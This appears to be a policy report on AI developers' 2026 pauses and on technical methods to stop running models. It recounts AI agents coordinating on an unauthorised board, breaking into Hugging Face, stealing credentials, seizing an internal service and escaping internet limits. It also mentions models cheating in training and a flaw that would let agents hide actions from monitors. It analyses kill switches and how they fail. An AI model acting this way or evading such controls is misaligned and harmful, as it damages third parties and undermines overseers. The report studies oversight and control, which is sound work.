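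OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes apply a rule to itself even when that brings delays and extra security work. Nobody forced OpenAI to do so. But it was already under scrutiny after one of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and it planned to let government agencies test Astra. If it had claimed that the model was below the threshold, those testers might well have found that this was false.

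## What developers did when they paused

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026 without a government ordering them to. Most of these pauses came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI's records of that incident show, in places to the minute, how long the company took to notice what its agents were doing and to stop them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

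OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

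Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

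Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. OpenAI did not know about the attack and did nothing to end it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach. Many of the agents' runs had ended the day before, and METR could not establish why.

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

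### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had seen signs of the same behaviour since late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI did not stop the work, and the leaders who handled the next incident in July did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

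A week later, heavy use by the agents brought down an internal service, and on 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the flaws and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) that night, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI did stop the tests, but it resumed them after repairing the service, without addressing why its agents kept attacking it.

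Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The June decision is the hardest to defend, because staff had already linked the alert to the test and would have lost little by stopping it. But they probably took the alert for a strange technical problem in a research system, and nobody had yet seen such agents attack another company.

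### From the alert to containment

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents that were now attacking the company's own systems. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, in those systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It blocked ExploitGym completely that day and announced its involvement on 21 July. Shutting down the research model took longer. By 23 July staff had locked down the weights and reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI ended all training and inference with the research model and its derivatives. But on 29 July staff found one more version from the same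 family still running. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI began stopping the test about eight and a half days after the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data on 11 July, and 22 days after the on-call advice of 27 June.

OpenAI now expects its staff to respond much faster. When its monitoring raises an alert of the most serious kind, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the alert of 19 July, they would have had to pause by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the secrets. The rule also means staff no longer need proof of danger to stop a run, which might have changed the decision in June. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

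The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But its researchers had used what they learned from the incident to make the monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same incident probably overstates how well they work.

Most of what the public knows about the response comes from OpenAI. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company, but their remit did not include how OpenAI investigated the incident or planned to prevent another. OpenAI also set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be credible on the main points, since a company trying to protect its reputation would hardly have invented the advice of 27 June.

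### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused any use of its most capable models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then decided case by case which uses could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI announced the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, after it had ended. The company had used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring, and had resumed smaller-scale training.

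The restriction on Astra that OpenAI announced on 7 August had a different cause. Tests over the previous few days had shown large gains in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, as OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Work that already met the stricter security requirements continued. On 18 August many Astra projects had yet to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

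OpenAI waited longer to restart its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the run was still on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The incident happened the same day, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI made repairs and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training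 on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During that pause OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

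### Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its records and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened during tests run by an outside company, in an environment that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its tests of Claude Mythos 5.

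Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. By 31 August the tests were running again, with automatic monitoring inside the company and new rules for outside testers. Most of the training had also resumed, but some environments were still waiting for staff review or an updated monitor.

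Anthropic had also stopped work twice earlier in the year, before any of these incidents came to light. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to cheat at its training tasks, so it discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was adding environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and required staff to re-certify each one they repaired.

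Meta's case is less well documented. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay while suggesting the industry did not need a general slowdown.

### The stops compared

The table leaves out the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which a government ordered.

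| Stop in 2026 | Cause | Scope | Length | Before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs of cheating in training | One training run | Three days of training discarded | Changed the training environments |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to those environments | About a month | Repaired and re-certified them |
| OpenAI, 5 July | Agents took over an internal service | Cybersecurity tests | About two days | Repaired the service |
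| OpenAI, 19–29 July | Security alert, then the link to Hugging Face | ExploitGym and the research model | Model deactivated | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, by mid-August | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Improved isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Astra's test results | Astra work below the new standard | Varied by project | Moved each project to secure systems |
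| OpenAI, until 28 August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's results | Largest reinforcement-learning run | Under six weeks if it began after 20 July | Met new security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests | Over by 31 August | Introduced rules for testers |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during tests | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, some longer | Added a monitor and reviews |
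| Meta, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Tested defences and made repairs |
| OpenAI, late September | Internal test results | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not known | Not known |

Seven of these twelve stops followed an incident, at least in part. Four followed tests or internal checks, and the cause of Meta's delay is unclear.

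The four pauses that followed tests are better evidence that a developer will act before harm occurs. Anthropic's freeze in April is especially good evidence, because it lasted a month and no outsider was asking for it. In the same period, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the reassignment as part of the response to the July incidents, but Anthropic's account dates it to the spring. Despite this work, Anthropic missed the danger that materialised. It admits that it neglected its tests, especially those run by outside companies, and that staff wrongly dismissed some warnings about training environments as false alarms.

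### What the policies required

Only the August restriction on Astra clearly followed from a published policy. OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework's rule on safeguards during development when it only suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level, which is how an if-then commitment with a safety buffer should work.

The framework did not prevent the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical in July, and below that level the framework required safeguards only before release. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, so the framework did not require safeguards for it. On 18 August OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the framework.

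Anthropic's two promises to delay apply to models that can automate AI research, and neither depends on an incident during a test, so the company's pause in the summer was voluntary. A developer that pauses voluntarily can be more flexible than its policy, but outsiders can't predict what it will do next time.

### Who decided that it was safe to resume

In every case where work is known to have resumed, the company itself decided to restart it. OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its parent foundation's board oversaw the repairs after the Hugging Face attack, but no outside body had to approve the restart. Since August, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

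OpenAI's decisions to resume do not have a good record. Agents reached the internet within a day of the restart on 7 July, and a research model did so again in September, 23 days after the large run restarted in August. The September incident had a different immediate cause, so it does not prove that the August repairs were poor. But OpenAI had said it was making it harder for a single failure to let a model reach the internet, and a configuration error still let one do so.

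Outside checks remain incomplete. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

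### What the stops cost

OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. The two pauses with published lengths, two weeks and 11 days, add up to 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year. The company probably lost less time than that, because the first pause covered only part of its training and staff used both pauses to do work they would have needed to do anyway.

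Customers lost little, since the Hugging Face incident did not interrupt OpenAI's products and none of the voluntary stops in the table withdrew a model already in public use. OpenAI released Astra six days after it restarted the large run, and its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more in lost sales, but OpenAI could keep selling the previous version.

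OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in the same summer. They had not agreed to do so, but each would have fallen less far behind than if it had paused alone. The gain from continuing (*G* in the earlier inequality) was unusually small, so these pauses don't show what either company would do if its main rival kept training at full speed.

### Two readings of the record

Defenders of voluntary stops can point out that no law required these companies to stop, and that they used the time to fix real problems. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the systems around them instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also reacted faster in September, when it paused on the day of the incident, than in the summer, when it let its agents carry on for weeks after the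 first warnings.

Both companies cited the incidents as reasons for their August pauses. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter on slowing AI development, which both companies had endorsed, but the incidents are a simpler explanation. Roon, an online commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the letter but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

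Critics can reply that the stops were short and partial, and that the largest came too late. Hugging Face had ended the attack on it six days before OpenAI began stopping the test behind it. OpenAI's test of Astra is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the company designed it around a known incident and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Later versions may not keep the improvement, since GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly failed to stay within its limits.

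Commercial developers have stopped voluntarily, but the record gives little reason to expect a long stop, or one that takes a profitable model away from its users. In November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research. This is a modest improvement, because the wait does not depend on someone first detecting a problem.

The public also knows much more about the times developers paused than about the times they saw a warning and carried on. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these cases may have been minor, and the company found some of them only when it searched its records after July. But they far outnumbered the pauses, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how many its staff noticed at the time and let pass.

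## How a running model is stopped

To stop a model, engineers have to find and switch off everything that is running it. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) sorts the ways of doing this into levels, from the chips and their power supply up to the software and network connections through which a model acts. Each level has an owner who is technically able to carry out the stop and who may not be the developer. For example, a cloud company may own the servers while a business customer controls the passwords that its agent uses. Most levels allow either narrow or broad stops. A network operator can block one address or thousands, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

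### Restricting users and functions

The narrowest way to stop a model is to suspend an account or cancel its API key, the code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify itself. The developer's servers normally check the key every time, so new requests fail within seconds or minutes. Requests already under way may still finish, and some systems issue temporary passes that keep working until they expire, often after about an hour. A suspended user can open another account, steal someone else's key or reach the same model through a company that resells it.

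Throttling limits how many requests a user can send or a model can process in a given time. It takes effect about as quickly as a suspension but leaves legitimate customers with a slower service, so it suits cases where nobody yet knows how serious the problem is. It does little to stop misuse that takes only a few requests, such as getting instructions for making a poison.

A developer can also disable one capability. If it disconnects the model from a web browser or a tool for running code, the model can't use that tool, however a user words the request. But a business that has connected the model to its own tools must disconnect them itself. Blocking a topic is less reliable than removing a tool, because a filter has to detect forbidden requests and users can rephrase them.

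If a new model is faulty, the developer can switch all users back to the previous one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The company said the full rollback took about 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable during the switch. But an older model may have the same dangerous ability, and customers may have built products that need the new one.

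Reverting to an earlier version can also make things worse if nobody has rehearsed it. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital began sending unintended orders to the stock market after a faulty software update. Engineers had installed the new software on seven servers but missed an eighth, where an old, defective function was still active. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the other seven, which set off the old function there too. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes.

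### Ending agents and revoking their credentials

Software called a harness connects an agent's model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools. Operators therefore need to end the harness's processes from outside, which takes seconds on a machine they control. Whether a model would try to prevent this is a separate problem.

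After the operator ends an agent's process, programs it scheduled and other agents it started can still run. Any process that has the agent's passwords can also keep using them. The operator must therefore revoke the agent's credentials at every service that accepts them, including services run by other companies. Temporary credentials on Amazon's cloud can last up to 12 hours unless an administrator blocks them.

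Operators can easily revoke the credentials they gave an agent, but in July OpenAI's agents also used stolen ones. Responders who don't know what an agent has taken may have to replace every password it could have read. This can take days, so they may need to cut off the network in the meantime.

### Stopping all inference

A popular model runs as many identical copies in data centres in several countries. Its developer may also offer it through other companies' clouds, as Anthropic does with its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To end all inference, the developer has to stop every copy on its own servers and get each partner to do the same.

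Engineers have designed these systems to survive failures, and the software often can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a failure. If a copy stops, a program starts a replacement. If a region goes offline, other regions take over its users. If an operator shuts down copies one at a time, new ones may therefore start just as fast. The operator first has to change the setting for how many copies should run, in every region, and switch off automatic replacement. The Indian Express (2026) notes that data centres also have backup systems that save work in progress during an outage, so a job may resume when the machines restart.

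Technology companies practise keeping services running much more than they practise shutting them down. Engineers at Netflix regularly move all their users out of one cloud region to check that the others can handle the extra traffic, and by 2018 they could do this in under ten minutes. An AI developer could build an equally fast command to stop a model everywhere. It would need to agree the procedure with its cloud partners beforehand, because a partner that receives an unexpected order to switch off a profitable service will want to confirm that the order is genuine.

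The main objection to stopping all inference is that it would harm people who rely on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that it could disrupt businesses overnight. The disruption might resemble that of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and hospitals cancelled operations.

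Customers can reduce this harm by listing the processes that depend on a model and preparing a substitute for the important ones, as several people ITPro interviewed recommend. A second AI supplier may not be enough, because it might not have the computing power to serve millions of users who switched on the same afternoon, and the stop might cover that supplier too. A hospital therefore needs a way to work without any outside model, even if it is slower.

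The developer could also keep a restricted service running for hospitals and power companies while stopping everything else. This would make sense if the danger came from criminals with ordinary accounts. But if the model itself were attacking the networks it had access to, the exempted customers could be the ones most at risk.

### Cutting the network or the power

The stops described so far are commands to software, and the software may not respond. Designers should at least plan for losing control of a server, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of one of the company's internal services in 2026. Later that month, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treated the idea of an AI changing the passwords on its own servers and locking out the people in charge as science fiction.

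Physical cuts avoid this problem. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Disconnecting a data centre from the outside network immediately ends its agents' access to other organisations. But the computers inside keep running, and agents in the same building can still work together.

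Cutting a network connection can also hinder the people who cut it. On 4 October 2021 a mistaken command during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres around the world. Restoring the service took about six hours, partly because engineers had lost their usual repair tools and had trouble getting into their buildings. Responders to an AI incident would need a separate way to talk to each other and reach the machines.

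A data centre's computers keep running when its grid supply is cut, because batteries take over at once and generators then start and can run for as long as they have fuel. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to their own supplies almost simultaneously. The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and its operators had to act to bring the voltage back down. Shutting off a data centre therefore also requires switching off its backup power, and the grid operator should be warned first.

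Turning off the power stops every computer in the building, including those of other customers. One of those customers may be the hospital whose records the responders were trying to protect. The weights remain on the disks, so somebody can restart the model later. Feldgoise and colleagues advise whoever orders a stop to look for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. Finding it requires knowing where the incident is coming from, who owns the relevant equipment, how to contact that owner and how to check that the measure has worked.

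### Copies that nobody can recall

These methods work only on machines that responders can find. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta demanded that websites remove them, but it could not retrieve the copies people already had. If a developer publishes weights deliberately, copies will likely be on computers in many countries within hours.

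Thieves could copy a model's weights quickly. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could copy it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Slower connections and monitoring that detects large transfers would give defenders more time.

Governments could then ask websites to delete the stolen files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. This would probably make the largest models harder to use, because they need servers that few people own, but smaller models run on ordinary equipment. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones and laptops as well as in data centres, and that anyone who wanted to shut it all down would first have to find it.

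### A system that has spread around the world

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered the extreme case of an AI that is out of human control, running in many countries and threatening a catastrophe. He looked for measures the United States could take quickly on its own.

One option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. Large network companies tell each other which routes lead to which addresses, and if all the biggest ones withdrew their routes together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and monitoring systems would probably detect the change and start reversing it. Another target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them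 have their headquarters in the United States. Even if all the root servers stopped working, other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day. An AI could also avoid lookups by using numerical addresses directly.

Cutting cables would be even slower. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic, as well as satellites and private lines. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchange sites and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but that nobody could cut every route in time.

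He also considered exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. One explosion would cover about 100,000 square kilometres with a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the pulse's strength to a tenth, so many data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. A third option is to release another AI to hunt down the first, but nobody knows whether this would work or whether people could control the second AI.

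Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a spread matters most. His analysis does not cover local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, so it is a poor argument against building ordinary shutdown controls, which could stop a system before it spreads.

### The time budget

A stop prevents serious harm only if people notice the danger, decide what to do and carry out the stop before the harm occurs. If these steps take *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, and serious harm would occur at time *T* after the dangerous behaviour began, the condition is

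*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ < *T*.

Suppose agents break into a water company's network and could interrupt the supply 360 minutes later. The developer's monitoring takes 210 minutes to detect them. Managers take another 160 minutes to establish what is happening and agree to stop the agents, and engineers then need 20 minutes to do it. The developer therefore stops the agents after 390 minutes, which is 30 minutes too late.

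| Case | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 210 min | 160 min | 20 min | 390 min | 30 min late |
| The switch works instantly | 210 min | 160 min | 0 min | 370 min | 10 min late |
| Staff must decide within 30 minutes | 210 min | 30 min | 20 min | 260 min | 100 min to spare |
| Monitoring is twice as fast | 105 min | 160 min | 20 min | 285 min | 75 min to spare |
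| Quick decision, but cloud partners are unprepared | 210 min | 30 min | 180 min | 420 min | 60 min late |

Detection takes up more than half the time in the starting case and propagation only 5 per cent, so even a perfect switch would not save the water supply. The numbers are invented, but in July OpenAI also took much longer to recognise the danger and decide than to end the first runs. Propagation becomes the main problem when other companies have to help, as in the last row.

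These times also affect each other. A narrow stop takes longer to prepare because somebody has to find out exactly which agents and accounts are involved. A broad stop needs less investigation, but managers will hesitate longer before ordering it because it does more damage. Hall quotes Vermeer as saying that companies' incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one".

An automatic throttle can give managers more time to decide. Suppose the alert at minute 210 triggers a throttle that slows the agents to a tenth of their normal speed by minute 215. Their remaining 145 minutes of work will then take 1,450 minutes, or about a day, so managers can spend their 160 minutes deciding and still stop the agents in time. Throttling fails if the agents have already planted software that does the damage without them.

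A government may need far longer than a company to understand an incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four tabletop exercises at RAND in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's security advisers during a huge cyberattack. In the script, investigators took a week to establish that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and by then the agents had spread worldwide. The designers chose the one-week delay, so it doesn't measure how long a real investigation would take. But the players' preferred response depended on the culprit. They would have confronted China if it had launched the attack, but sought its help against a rogue AI.

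Players in all four exercises wanted to shut down infected machines, but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They had no list of what to unplug first and no way to coordinate with the companies that owned the equipment. Some suggested building physical switches into robots and other machines in case attackers took over the software.

### Testing a shutdown

A drill can show how long each step takes. Homeland Security News Wire describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost access to every system and has stopped acting. The organisation should repeat the drill with teams of agents, since testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

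Few organisations appear to be ready for such a test. ITPro reports that 79 per cent of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products and so benefits from alarming results, but the figure was well above the 60 per cent it had forecast. Some customers now ask AI suppliers to promise in their contracts that the system can be stopped, as the lawyer Nikki Bhargava explains in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Such a promise entitles customers to a working switch, but they still need a test to know whether they have one.

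In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez analysed 1,213 reports of AI incidents and found no usable stop in about 80 per cent of them, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal authority rather than technology. A drill should therefore include the people who would have to give the order to stop, as well as the engineers.

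Testing a complete stop of a large public model is disruptive because every customer loses the service. Stopping one region is less disruptive but proves less, because the system will move that region's users elsewhere, as it would in any power failure. The drill therefore tests whether the backup arrangements work, not whether the developer can stop the model despite them. A developer could instead test a full-scale stop when it retires an old model, after most customers have left. It could time how long each cloud partner takes to stop the model, then search for copies that are still running. When OpenAI shut down its research model in July, it overlooked one version for several days.

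### Systems that run only while authorised

An ordinary kill switch sends a stop signal, so the system keeps running if a fault, an attacker or the AI itself blocks that signal. Engineers can instead make the system stop unless it keeps receiving a signal. Many trains have a similar pedal or handle, which applies the brakes if the driver collapses and releases it.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could be designed to stop unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. The authorities could then halt the chips by withholding the message, without having to reach them. All the chips, including stolen ones, would stop within about a minute, as long as nobody had disabled the mechanism.

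Detecting a danger would take as long as before. The decision to stop the system might be quicker, depending on how the authorities approved each signal. If a computer sent signals automatically unless someone objected, people would still have to notice the danger and agree to object. If a person had to approve every signal, disagreement or delay would stop the system. But nobody can review a model every minute, so frequent signals would have to be automatic.

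Frequent signals also create a risk of accidental shutdown. If chips need a signal every minute, a two-minute fault at the authority could halt every chip in the country. With a permit lasting a week, the authority could be offline for several days before anyone was affected, but a stop might take a week. A designer might use both, with the developer sending a one-minute signal to a single risky agent and a government issuing much longer permits for all the chips.

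### Licences that expire

Chips could use digital signatures to check such a permit. The authority keeps a secret number, the private key, and the manufacturer puts a matching public key in each chip. The authority writes a permit that names the chip and an expiry date, and signs it with the private key. The chip can check the signature with the public key but can't produce one itself. When the permit expires, the chip stops or becomes very slow. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection, because staff can bring a new permit on a memory stick.

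If licences last seven days and the authority stops renewing them, every chip will stop within seven days. If expiry dates are spread evenly over the week, about 43 per cent of the chips will have stopped after three days. A chat service would gradually lose capacity. A large training run might halt sooner, because its chips work together and losing a few can interrupt all of them. The seven-day limit holds only if the authority refuses to issue licences in advance, since an operator already holding licences for the next ten weeks could keep running for that long.

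A week is far too long to wait to stop the attack on the water company. Expiring licences suit slower cases, such as a developer that ignores an order to stop or a smuggler who has taken chips abroad.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes this idea, known as offline licensing, in its plan for a "pause button" for AI training. In the main version, the licence allows a certain number of calculations. The licence would last twice as long on a chip running at half speed, so guaranteeing a stop within a week also requires a time limit and a clock that the owner can't turn back. The paper cites Intel's On Demand scheme, in which the company remotely activates extra features on its processors, as evidence that manufacturers can control chips after selling them.

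The paper also describes other hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into chips or the equipment around them that limit or report what the chips do. Some of these would not stop a model that is already running.

| Mechanism | Effect on a running model | Resistance to tampering | Time needed, as estimated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing through firmware | Stops it when the licence expires | Low | Under a year |
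| Limits on connections between chips ("fixed set") | Little, unless the model needs many connected chips | Medium | Under a year |
| Model locking, which encrypts the weights | Prevents unapproved use outside the secure system | High with secure hardware | One to five years |
| Caps on training computation | None on a model trained within the cap | High | Several years |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Depends on the rules the chips enforce | High | Several years |

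The estimates come from Al Ramiah and colleagues, who took them from earlier proposals, and nobody has tested them at scale. Firmware licences are quick to introduce because manufacturers can update firmware, the basic software built into a device, on chips they have already sold. But a well-funded owner may be able to alter the firmware and remove the check.

Fixed-set limits, which are meant to prevent anyone from connecting enough chips for a large training run, are becoming less effective. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that they could spread training across distant groups of chips with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and get similar results.

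Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND examined offline licensing and fixed sets in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). They considered whether the United States could exempt chips with such limits from its export controls. An exemption would give manufacturers and foreign buyers a reason to accept the limits, because the controls would still block sales of chips without them.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

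A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put an AI chip and a small supervising processor together in a sealed box. The supervising processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data and block work that broke the agreed rules. If anyone opened the box, the device could disable itself. Because the rules would be software, governments could change them without replacing the chips. They might begin with a limit on training and later require a current licence to run a particular model.

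The supervisors could also count the calculations in a large training run. Each would attach a signed receipt to its results, stating how many calculations produced them, and pass the receipt to the next chip. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model without revealing the developer's data. A developer might try to evade a cap by dividing the run into many small jobs, so inspectors would need to link the receipts from different places.

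FlexHEGs do not exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose publishing the design of the supervisor and the box, so that rival countries can check it for hidden functions. A country would still have to trust that the factory had followed the published design, and it might want its own inspectors there.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A server in a known place sends a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the message has to travel both ways, a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make a distant chip seem close without extracting its signing key.

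A location check helps the authorities identify which building to disconnect, or which chips should not get a new licence, but it does not stop a model by itself.

The US Chip Security Act would introduce checks on the location of exported chips to prevent smuggling to China. It would also require manufacturers to report credible signs of smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

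The Chip Security Act would require a mechanism that shows whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but it would not create a kill switch. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The mechanism could be a signal from the chip, or the department could choose periodic inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspection they knew was coming. The requirement covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not help anyone stop a model in a data centre in Texas.

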